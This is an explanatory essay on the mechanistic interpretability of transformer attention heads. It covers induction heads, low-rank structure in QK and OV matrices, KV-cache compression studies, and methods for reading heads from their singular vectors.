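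DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the residual stream vector x_j at each position into a shorter latent vector c_j = W_C x_j and builds every head's keys and values from it. If U is the matrix a head uses to turn c_j into a key, that head's QK matrix is W_Qᵀ U W_C. This is another low-rank product, but all heads in the layer share W_C, so everything they read from earlier positions through c_j has to fit in its 512 entries, compared with a d_model of 7,168. The model also normalises the latent vector and adds a small rotary key that all heads share. A complete score is therefore the sum of a content term, whose matrix is fixed up to scale, and a positional term, whose matrix depends on the offset.

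Some recent open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, normalise each query and key before taking their dot product. Leaving out learned weights, the score is then

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (‖W_Q x_i‖ ‖W_K x_j‖)

up to a constant, and it is no longer bilinear, which means that doubling x_j doesn't double the score and the contributions of different components don't simply add up. Suppose a query is (1, 0) and a key is (3, 0), so that their normalised score is 1. An MLP now adds (0, 4) to the key. This is perpendicular to the query, and in the plain form of attention it would have no effect, but here it lengthens the key from 3 to 5 and reduces the score to 0.6. As with layer normalisation, we can freeze the lengths for one text and recover a linear account. But there is now a separate length for each head at each position, and a component can affect attention without writing anything that the query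 matches. The overall size of the singular values also stops carrying information, because multiplying all of W_Q by ten changes nothing.

### The number of heads

The remaining difference is size. The table gives the number of ways to choose heads from different layers, so that each head after the first can receive the previous one's output.

| Model | Layers × heads | Heads | Pairs of heads | Chains of three |
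|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer toy model | 2 × 12 | 24 | 144 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 144 | 9,504 | 380,160 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 507,904 | 163 million |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 12.9 million | 21.5 billion |

Each pair can interact by Q-, K- or V-composition, so the largest model in the table has about 39 million possible interactions between two heads. A computer can calculate a score for each from the weights, but people can't examine more than a tiny fraction. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that virtual heads, which barely mattered with two layers, would be much more important in deep models because deep models have so many more of them.

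### The first test in large models

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues published the first broad test of whether the findings from small models carry over to larger ones. They hypothesized that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting tokens better the more of the text it has already seen, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

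"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six arguments that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning in transformers of any size. It follows 34 models through training. The small ones have one to six layers with 12 heads per layer, with or without MLPs. Six larger models, all with MLPs, range from 13 million parameters and 4 layers to 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 1,600 heads.

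1. *Timing.* Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss). This happened in models of all sizes, and the loss curve had a visible bump at the same point. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no such period.
2. *A changed architecture.* The researchers let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, so that a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier.
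3. *Ablation.* In small attention-only models, removing induction heads took away almost all in-context learning.
4. *Examples.* In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copy repeated random tokens also did more abstract things. One attended to the corresponding word in another language during translation. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines from the same category. (Later work found a similar "fuzzy" induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.)
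5. *Mechanism.* The weights of small models show how induction heads work, and a head that works this way should improve predictions late in a text.
6. *Continuity.* Nearly all the measurements looked alike in small and large models, which suggests that the cause is the same.

The ablations are by far the strongest of these, and the path expansion described earlier let the researchers interpret them so confidently. In an attention-only model, all in-context learning must come from heads, since the direct path depends only on the current token. Olsson and colleagues removed heads while keeping all attention patterns fixed, which subtracts exactly the terms in the expansion that contain the removed head (up to the final normalisation).

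With MLPs, the terms no longer add up in this way. Removing a head might disrupt some neurons by shifting their inputs, even if the head had no real role in the behaviour. Or a neuron may need only one of two heads, so removing either one alone has no visible effect. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" therefore treats its ablations of small models with MLPs as clear evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggestive evidence that they account for *most* of it.

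"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for its larger models. Each ablation was run on 10,000 texts at every saved stage of training, and larger models have more heads and need more computation per run. The evidence for these models is therefore mostly correlational, and it comes from only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, compared with 200 of each small model. The paper also raises an alternative explanation. The short period early in training might be when a model first learns to compose heads, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. A large model has room for many more such circuits. In a small departure from the smaller models, those with more than 16 layers had a few heads that attend as induction heads do but lower the logit of the token they attend to.

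### What later work confirmed and qualified

Other researchers soon confirmed the basic mechanism in small models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing attention patterns in two-layer attention-only models with idealised ones. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, the simple textbook rule (attend to the start of the text and to exact matches) recovered only about 65%, so even in the best-understood case it leaves out about 35% of what the head's attention pattern contributes. Matching on two preceding tokens added another 10 points.

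Heads that behave like induction heads also exist in much larger models. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) scored all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model, on repeated random tokens. A small set scored well on both finding the earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed it. These heads overlapped to varying degrees with the ones that mattered most on 14 language tasks, according to a gradient-based estimate. Removing about 70% of all heads, starting with the least important, caused little loss of accuracy, but that still leaves nearly 1,400 heads to interpret. The behavioural scores don't establish that the high-scoring heads use K-composition through a small subspace, as heads in the small models did, and the overlap doesn't establish that the important heads matter because of induction.

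The most important qualification is that "in-context learning" often refers to few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model completes a new one. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) separates tasks whose answer is in the prompt from tasks like "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the model can't literally copy the answer, "Cairo", because it isn't in the prompt.

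*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find the function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups of heads barely overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other.

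This correlation had misled earlier work. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but left the top function vector heads intact, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as when they ablated random heads. Ablating function vector heads while leaving induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so studying only small models would have led to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

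Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis does better on the measure they used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this difference more than function vector heads did, although their advantage shrank as models grew. Below 160 million parameters, neither kind had a clear effect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split over texts of 4,096 tokens. Ablating function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing with position until it exceeded the damage from ablating function vector heads.

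Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, while the reverse never happened. They speculate that induction makes it easier to learn the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, the 2022 timing argument could be right about early training and still be misleading about the finished model.

Induction heads are causally important in models with MLPs when the task consists of repeating patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model, while ablating as many other heads had little effect. Removing only one induction head gives weaker results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the top induction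 head in small open models and found a significant effect on copying in three, but a weak or insignificant one in the GPT-2 family. One possible reason is that several heads share the behaviour. In the same study, removing the MLP in the induction head's layer hurt copying about as much or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

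## How low the rank is in trained models

All these designs limit a head's rank to d_head, but a 128-dimensional head might use all 128 dimensions or only a few. One way to find out is to measure effective rank, both in the head's weights and in the attention scores it produces on real text. A high effective rank in the weights would be evidence that they aren't concentrated in a few dimensions. The head could still use only a few dimensions on real text, which a low effective rank in the scores would suggest.

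### Weights against scores

Lee made both measurements for every head in five models. The count for the weights uses the singular values of W_QK. For the scores, Lee ran the models on 256-token extracts from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, Adam Smith and the King James Bible, and took each head's 256 by 256 table of query-key scores, with rotary encodings applied in the models that have them.

Before decomposing a table, Lee subtracts each row's average from that row, so that (7, 6, 5) becomes (1, 0, −1). This row-centring doesn't affect attention, because softmax gives the same output when every score in a row shifts by the same amount. Without this step, a query that scores highly against every key would add a lot of irrelevant variance.

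The table gives the median number of components that hold 90% and 99% of the variance.

| Model | d_head | Weights, 90% | Scores, 90% | Weights, 99% | Scores, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 | 61 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 38 | 8 | 54 | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128 | 75 | 11 | 107 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 128 | 70 | 11 | 104 | 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 128 | 66 | 10 | 102 | 38 |

Reaching 90% takes 38 to 75 components for the weights but only 2 to 11 for the scores. Between the two Llama models, the head dimension doubles and the count for the weights roughly doubles with it, but the count for the scores only rises from 8 to 11. Lee concludes that the weights are incompressible and that the scores are concentrated in a few components because of the text.

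"Incompressible" is a little strong. The weights' spectrum, which Lee calls flat, reaches 90% of the variance with fewer components than the 58 of 64, or 116 of 128, that a perfectly flat one would need. In Llama 3.2 1B, the ten strongest components hold 42% of the variance, compared with 16% if all were equal. The gap between weights and scores also depends on the threshold. The weights need about 5 to 25 times as many components as the scores at 90%, but only 2 to 3.5 times as many at 99%. Still, no small set of components comes close to holding most of a typical head's weights, which counts against the claim that the weights are concentrated in these models.

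*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) explains why weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of a model's weights, lowers the rank of W_QK. A component of strength 4 incurs the smallest penalty when it has strength 2 in both W_Q and W_K, which gives 2² + 2² = 8. For a component of strength 1, the smallest penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. Because the penalty is proportional to the strength, the pressure on a component doesn't fade as it shrinks, and weak components can disappear entirely. The same holds for OV matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed the effect in trained models and found that it can damage language models. According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), default weight decay leaves both W_QK and the OV matrix near full rank, while a much stronger setting of 1.0 roughly halves the rank of W_QK.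 A developer could therefore train a model with more concentrated heads than the ones Lee measured.

### Does the subspace change with the text?

Lee's paper is a short single-author preprint, and some of its choices complicate the comparison in the table. W_QK leaves out rotary encodings while the scores include them. This can't be the cause of the gap, because GPT-2 has no rotary encodings and shows the largest gap. Lee also doesn't mention folding the normalisation weights into W_QK, which would change its singular values. About half the entries in each score table are for keys that come after the query, and the model never uses those entries.

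A high variance share may also simply reflect attention to the first token. In a companion paper, *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), Lee plots one head of Llama 3.2 1B in which the first token's centred score averages about 6.1, against 1.5 for a token attending to itself. Many heads put attention on the first token when it isn't useful elsewhere. Row-centring doesn't remove this pattern, because the pattern runs down a column. In GPT-2, a single component holds 72% of the variance in a typical head's scores. If that component mostly expresses "attend to the start", it tells us little about how the head handles content. Lee doesn't check whether it does, or whether random tokens would give equally concentrated scores. The concentration also weakens slightly on longer texts, with the top 20 components holding 98% of the variance at 256 tokens and 96% at 512 to 1,024.

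Lee argues that no fixed set of directions can capture a head's scores, because the right set changes with every context. The more serious problem is that Lee's evidence doesn't show that the set changes. Lee counted the components on each text, and the count varied by about one between texts, but Lee didn't compare the components' directions. Flat weights with concentrated scores don't imply that the directions change, either.

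Suppose a head has 64 equally strong components, but in every text the residual stream varies ten times as much along the first component's two directions as along any other component's. A component's contribution to a score is the product of its query side and its key side, so the first component contributes 100 times as much as each of the others. Its contribution has 10,000 times the variance of any other and accounts for more than 99% of the total variance. This head has perfectly flat weights and scores of effective rank 1, yet the same component would be enough for every text.

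Research on compressing the key-value cache provides some indirect evidence on which of these is closer to the truth. *SAKI-RoPE* (2026) compares ways of choosing 32 dimensions for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, on a text of 4,096 tokens. Directions taken from the weights alone recovered 37% of the 64 highest-scoring keys, while directions along which the keys actually vary recovered 75%. This supports Lee's claim that weights are a poor guide to what a head will do, but it doesn't show whether the better directions carry over to other texts.

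Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KV-CoRE*, pooled keys over whole datasets. If every text used unrelated directions, the pooled keys should spread over the whole space. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, the keys' spectrum remained clearly more concentrated than that of the values, and the keys' effective rank was similar for English datasets as different as medical questions and computer code. Some of this concentration may be irrelevant to attention, because the paper doesn't subtract the average key. A large average key shared by every text would appear as a strong component, although softmax would largely cancel its effect.

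Abdali, Ko and Cameron (2026) make a more direct comparison between *AttSVD*, a compression method that computes new directions for each prompt, and KQ-SVD, which fixes its directions in advance from a calibration set. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.5.

| Dimensions kept, of 128 | New directions for each prompt | Fixed directions |
|---|---|---|
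| about 102 | 48.5 | 47.4 |
| about 77 | 47.8 | 45.2 |

The fixed directions do worse, and the difference grows as the number of dimensions falls. But at 77 dimensions they still retain 93% of the original score, so the useful directions must overlap a good deal between prompts. The comparison isn't entirely fair to KQ-SVD, since AttSVD also stores the most recent tokens exactly. It also doesn't show what happens at the ten or so dimensions that Lee's counts suggest, where there is much less room for directions that suit every text.

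### Variance and importance

Even on a single text, the strongest components can miss much of what a head does. Lee rebuilt the score tables from their ten strongest components, applied softmax, and measured the ℓ₁ distance between the result and the original attention patterns. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights. It ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of attention that ends up in the wrong place. The median distance was 0.31 to 0.46, depending on the model, so about 16% to 23% of the attention was misplaced. In the worst rows, roughly half or more was misplaced. With 40 components, the median distance fell to between 0.05 and 0.14.

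Softmax exponentiates the scores, so an error of 1 in a single score changes that token's weight relative to the others by a factor of 2.7, even though it hardly affects the variance of the whole table of scores. A low-rank approximation that keeps 90% of the variance may therefore lose the entry that explains a prediction.

Measuring keys alone has a further weakness, which *SAKI-RoPE* points out: keys may vary a lot along a direction in which no query has a component. Before applying the SVD, its method scales the keys according to the strength of the prompt's queries in each direction, and weights each value by how much attention it receives. The choice of directions mattered a great deal. With 64 of 128 dimensions, this method kept Qwen3-8B at its original LongBench average of 51.8, whereas an ordinary SVD of the keys and values with the same number of dimensions reduced it to 43.3.

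Matching the attention pattern more closely doesn't always help either. *DimPO* (2026) trains shorter queries and keys to preserve which keys a head prefers. With this method applied to half its layers, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 95% of its score on RULER, a long-context test. A version trained to reproduce the attention weights matched them better but did worse on the test. It's therefore unclear whether errors as large as the ones Lee found are harmful, since Lee didn't measure their effect on the models' predictions.

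In *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the average singular values of queries and keys decline rapidly in Qwen 2.5 7B and a long-context version of Llama 3 8B. Their method uses low-rank scores only to shortlist tokens, then computes exact attention over the shortlist, so it can tolerate errors in those scores. On a RULER task that involves tracking variables through 4,000 tokens, the original Llama model scored 99%. With a shortlist of 256 tokens, rank 16 gave 98.8% and rank 8 only 56.8%. Lengthening the shortlist to 1,024 tokens raised the rank 8 score to 100%. A few dimensions are evidently enough to narrow the search, but picking out the right token takes more. Even rank 32 wasn't always enough at 128,000 tokens, where the method scored 42% on one retrieval task and a rival method scored 99%.

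### Keys and values

Most studies find that keys compress further than values. Chen and colleagues found this in every model and dataset they tested. They measured effective rank without a threshold, by dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them, computing the entropy of the resulting shares, and raising e to that power. For two components with singular values 5 and 1, this gives about 1.6, while the 90% rule gives 1.

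In the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, Abdali and colleagues needed about 65 of 128 dimensions to preserve 99.7% of the weighted variance in the keys, and about 127 for the values. By default, their method sets a layer's rank by the head that needs the most dimensions, so a typical head may need fewer. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between keys and values in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing half the keys with linear predictions lowered the average score on mathematics tasks from 36.8% to 34.8%, while replacing half the values lowered it to 32.5%.

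*DepthGraft* (2026) suggests that training causes the difference. Keys matter only through the attention weights, which depend on relative scores. Values pass through attention linearly, so each additional direction lets a head transmit more. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, gives some theoretical support for this in one-layer attention-only models that memorise simple facts, such as where a person was born. These models' capacity for facts depends more on the rank of the OV matrix than on that of the QK matrix.

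One reason is that a low-rank table of scores can still produce a high-rank attention pattern. If three tokens have equal scores, the table of scores has rank 1. But each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the rows of the attention pattern are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the pattern has rank 3. Softmax can't make up for low rank in the OV matrix this way, because that matrix acts linearly on each token's vector.

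Errors in keys can still do more harm than errors in values. *PuzzleKV* (2026) compresses Llama 3.1 8B in blocks of tokens and divides a total rank of 28 between keys and values. On RULER, a rank of 16 for keys and 12 for values gave an average of 86.2%, while the reverse gave 73.2%. RULER consists largely of retrieval tasks, where a slightly wrong key can send attention to the wrong token. *S⁴R* (2026) found that giving values more rank in Qwen3-4B raised the score slightly, from 47.8 to 48.1, but the effect varied with model size, and giving keys more rank was not tested.

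For interpretation, the difference in rank suggests that it will often take fewer dimensions to describe where a head attends than what it moves.

### What more rank lets a head do

Even if most of a head's dimensions are idle on any given page, training may fill them because some tasks need high rank. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, prove that a single high-rank head can do things that a huge number of low-rank heads can't. Their example is nearest-neighbour search. The input is a query point y and a list of other points, all of length 1 in d dimensions, and the output should be the listed point closest to y. For such points ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x·y, so the closest point is the one with the largest dot product. A single head can find it if its QK matrix is a large multiple of the identity matrix, and can return it if its OV matrix is the identity.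 This works for lists of any length.

A head of rank r compares the points along only r directions. With two points to choose from, a random rank-1 head picks the right one more than half the time, but only by a margin of order 1/√d. Specialising the heads doesn't help much, because the points are spread evenly over all directions. Amsel and colleagues prove that a layer needs at least roughly (d/r)^(1/ε) heads to get the squared error below ε. For errors of order 1/d, the required number is exponential in the dimension d. With d = 4096 and r = 128, their formula gives about 2^3322 heads, up to a constant factor, whereas a standard layer has 32. The proof covers rotary encodings and holds even if every head has a full-rank OV matrix.

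The theorem has limited relevance to language models. "Full rank" here means that d_head equals d_model, which isn't true of the production models discussed above, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a 128-dimensional head should use ten dimensions or all of them. The theorem also assumes inputs spread evenly over all directions, which text is not. Depth can also help low-rank heads. With two points to choose from, a second layer can take a majority vote among rank-1 heads, using a number of heads that grows only as d³/ε². But Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank model of fixed size can handle lists of every length. In their experiments with small transformers that included MLPs, five layers of half-rank heads did no better than one layer with a single full-rank head.

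The theorem helps explain how flat weights and concentrated scores can occur together. Amsel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a rank of about log N is enough to represent any sparse attention pattern over N tokens. A head can therefore need few dimensions for one text, while a rule that gives the right pattern on *every* text needs far more. An induction head, for example, performs something like a nearest-neighbour search when it looks for an earlier match to the current token. On a single page it has to distinguish only the tokens on that page, but over all its training text it has to distinguish the whole vocabulary.

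### From one prompt to the next

A small subspace that explains a head on one prompt may therefore not explain it on another. The directions that separate "D" from "and" in a story about the Dursleys might not help distinguish variable names in a computer program. The same uncertainty applies to any account based on a narrow set of prompts, including the three-dimensional query and key subspaces that researchers found in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using multiple-choice questions.

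One can test how well a subspace found on one text carries over by measuring how much of the head's attention the same subspace reproduces on an unrelated text. Comparing effective ranks isn't enough, because two subspaces of equal size may have nothing in common. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional head share about 8% of their variance, which is a baseline for judging the overlap between subspaces found on different texts.

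## Reading a head from the singular vectors of its weights

A head's weights, unlike its attention scores, don't change with the text, so their singular vectors give an interpreter a fixed list of directions, 64 or 128 on each side of each matrix. The spectra Lee measured are flat, so an interpreter can't safely discard most of them. Even a long list could be useful, however, if each direction stood for something recognisable.

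### From singular vectors to lists of words

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried a very simple way to find out.

1. Take the SVD of a head's OV matrix.
2. Multiply one of the output directions by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Read the highest-scoring tokens and decide whether they have anything in common.

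Millidge and Black worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, each of dimension 64. In one late head, the second-strongest direction gave words about writing, the seventh gave words about social media, and others were about recordings and newspapers. Another head in the same layer had no overall theme, but its individual directions had themes such as frost, water and dogs. The strongest direction in a head usually gave only very common words. Reversing both the input and output directions of an SVD component changes nothing, so its sign is arbitrary, and Millidge and Black read the words at both ends of each direction. Sometimes the two ends were opposites, such as fire and ice.

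Millidge and Black put the share of interpretable directions at about 70–80%, but this figure is based on counts from MLP weights, not attention heads. They spent about six hours labelling directions in GPT-2 medium's MLPs by hand, then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, the largest of which has under a billion parameters. Labelling 50 directions for every head in GPT-2 medium would have meant 19,200 lists and taken roughly 100 hours, so for heads they give only their impression that many directions in later layers were clear, that most in the early layers weren't, and that the lists often got worse after about the 30th direction. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, even with a second prompt to check its answers, and its labels didn't reproduce the decline among weaker directions that the hand labels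 showed.

As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to random matrices and got no readable lists, so it's unlikely that they were seeing themes in arbitrary words. A stricter control would use random directions within the space the same head writes to. If everything a head writes concerns publishing, any direction in that space might produce publishing words, and the singular vectors wouldn't be special. One reader of their work pointed out that applying SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document also gives readable themes, even though such a table doesn't compute anything. A readable list may therefore only reflect which words tend to occur together.

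Millidge and Black got better evidence by subtracting a single component from a head's OV matrix. After a prompt that strongly suggested "fire", removing the "fire" component lowered the word's log-probability much more than removing other components did, and removing the "ice" component raised it. But deleting one component rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work.

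The method worked much less well on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggest that these often match tokens by their relation to one another rather than by meaning. An induction head, for example, has to match every token with itself, so we wouldn't expect its directions to have themes.

Other researchers have since used the lists as supporting evidence. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B that push the model towards the true answer when a prompt asserts a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then asks for the same fact. Earlier researchers had found such heads in Pythia 1.4B using questions about capital cities. The singular vectors of those heads gave mostly geographical words, and the heads' effect didn't carry over well to other subjects. The 2025 paper also reports that the effect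 of such heads depends on the subject, more so in the larger model.

The other main finding is that the heads suppress copying in general, so when a prompt states the *true* fact, they suppress that as well. A word list would not have revealed this, because a list of place names may indicate a head's subject but can't distinguish a head that repeats place names from one that suppresses them. Telling them apart requires comparing the head's input with its output.

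### Matching inputs to outputs

Elhelo and Geva (2024) make this criticism of Millidge and Black in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Their own method, MAPS, uses pairs of tokens. They return to the OV table from the 2021 analysis, W_U W_OV W_E, which gives how attending to each token affects the logit of every other. To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, they take a list of pairs such as France and Paris and count how often the capital is among the 10 tokens (25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies) that the head promotes most when it attends to the country. A head counts as implementing the relation if this happens for at least 15% of the pairs, a threshold they chose partly by comparing with random heads.

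They applied this test to 20 relations in six models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. In Llama 3.1 8B, when they made each head attend only to the word in question, the scores from the weights correlated with the heads' actual outputs at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. With normal attention, most correlations stayed high but some fell, such as the one for mapping a word to its last letter, which dropped from 0.67 to 0.36.

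They also removed the heads that scored highest for a relation and measured how often the model still correctly answered questions about that relation. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Intact model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
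| Noun to pronoun | 88% | 46% | 86% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Removing the capital-city heads left accuracy on other tasks unchanged, while removing the comparative heads lowered it from 92% to 63%. In the Llama models, the drops were often smaller but still exceeded those in both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations. These results are impressive for a method that chooses heads without running the model. But the researchers removed up to 150 heads at a time, or up to 250 in the 70-billion-parameter model, so the results don't isolate a small mechanism.

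When there is no relation to test for, Elhelo and Geva look for the tokens whose embeddings a head stretches most relative to their original length. They take the top 30, list the five tokens that each one promotes most, and ask GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. Some of these heads extend periods of time, from day to month and from month to year. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last ones. In a study with human judges, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern was present.

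MAPS shows that one can learn a lot about heads in a 70-billion-parameter model from their weights. But it isn't evidence for low rank as a method, since the OV table works equally well at any rank.

Like the word lists, the method depends on the vocabulary. A table of single tokens has no natural row for a head that responds to position in a sentence or to an idiom of several words. Early layers may also compute features that only later layers use, and these needn't resemble any token. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge both limits. They also acknowledge that they leave out the QK matrix, so their scores describe what a head would do with a token, but not when it attends to that token.

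### Phrases instead of tokens

CLIP is trained to place images close to matching captions in a shared space, so researchers can compare the output directions of heads in its image model with whole phrases. *From Weights to Concepts* covers the last four of 24 layers in one version of CLIP, which gives 64 heads and 4,096 singular components. Its algorithm picks the phrase closest to an output direction, subtracts what that phrase accounts for, and repeats the search on the remainder, favouring phrases similar to those already chosen. A direction for red apples might come out as "red" plus "apple", whereas a search for the single nearest phrase would find only one of them.

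Listing the phrases nearest to each direction, much as Millidge and Black listed the nearest tokens, gave very coherent lists that reconstructed the directions poorly, and longer lists hardly helped. A list can therefore be easy to read because it covers only a narrow part of the direction. Choosing phrases purely for accuracy gave better reconstructions but less coherent lists. The full algorithm falls between the two, though its lists are coherent partly because it rewards similar phrases. Even 50 phrases didn't reconstruct every direction perfectly, but replacing all the last layer's output directions with their reconstructions barely changed the model's accuracy at classifying images.

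The researchers also edited the model and tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird in front of water. A language model picked out the components whose phrases concerned backgrounds, and the researchers set those components' singular values to zero. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random components lowered it to 45.1%. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the components. However, an earlier method, which uses activations to choose whole heads to remove, reached 68.0%, so splitting the heads into components added only 2.6 points. In other edits, rescaling components to suit a classification task gained at most one point, and suppressing components linked to nudity or violence raised safe image retrieval for unsafe captions only from 29.3%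 to 29.5%.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies singular vectors to MLP weights, again without training an auxiliary network.

### Why a singular vector might match a feature

SVD finds the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly, but these may not be the features a model uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* investigates when they are. It covers only QK matrices, where the word lists had failed, so its results don't justify reading OV matrices the same way.

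The study begins with a toy model that has 20 features in a 10-dimensional residual stream. Each token's vector is the sum of whichever features are present, at random strengths. The model learns the feature directions together with one attention head. One part of the loss trains the model to recover the feature strengths from the vector, and the other trains the head to attend to a key containing feature B when the query contains feature A. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value. Its query-side singular vector pointed along A, and its key-side singular vector pointed along B.

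A theorem supports this result. Let the columns of a matrix X be the features that may occur in a query, x_1 to x_N, and let Σ_X = XXᵀ. Define Y and Σ_Y in the same way for keys. If the head should attend when the query contains x_1 and the key contains y_1, the trained QK matrix has rank 1, and its singular vectors are

u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x_1 and v ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y_1

To see what Σ_X⁻¹ does, suppose there are only two query features, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. The formula gives u = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to x_2, so the head responds to x_1 but not to x_2. However, u is 37 degrees away from x_1. In general, the singular vector that detects a feature points in a different direction from the vector that represents it. Multiplying u by Σ_X and rescaling recovers x_1.

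The two coincide when the features are spread evenly over all directions, which makes Σ_X a multiple of the identity matrix. Three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another meet this condition. Each overlaps with the others, but a head that detects one of them has a singular vector exactly along it.

The theorem is weaker than it first appears because it assumes the rank and singular vectors of the QK matrix. In the proof, the head learns to copy the attention patterns of a "teacher" head, whose QK matrix is by definition a multiple of the rank-1 matrix (Σ_X⁻¹ x_1)(Σ_Y⁻¹ y_1)ᵀ. Two heads produce the same pattern only if their scores differ by a constant within each row, and with sufficiently varied keys this forces their QK matrices to be identical. The proof therefore shows only that a head trained to copy this teacher would end up with the same matrix. The choice of teacher is reasonable,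 since its matrix is the least-squares solution for a head that should score 1 for the right pair of features and 0 for every other pair. But the toy experiments are stronger evidence, because their target depends on the features themselves.

Real features also aren't evenly spread. The researchers write Σ_X as a multiple of I + E_X, where E_X measures the unevenness, and prove that the singular vector stays close to the feature if E_X and its counterpart for keys are small enough. If both are the same size, the formula usefully limits the angle between the singular vector and the feature only when that size is below about 0.11. Using sparse autoencoder dictionaries as a stand-in for GPT-2's real features, the researchers measured sizes between 10 and 55. These are about a hundred or more times too large for the guarantee to apply to GPT-2.

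Singular vectors could still align with features without a guarantee. The researchers froze the toy model's features, stretched them along one random direction until the unevenness matched GPT-2's, and trained only the head. The average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. Because the head had ten singular vectors in ten dimensions, a random direction would have an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest one. The paper doesn't report this baseline, which is calculated from the set-up. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X improved the match significantly. In a real model, the covariance of the residual stream might replace Σ_X, but this would be accurate only if features occurred independently and about equally often.

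### Several features in one head

Singular vectors are at right angles to one another, so a head's features can't all match them unless the features are nearly at right angles too. For example, any one of the three features at 120 degrees can match a singular vector, but no two can at once.

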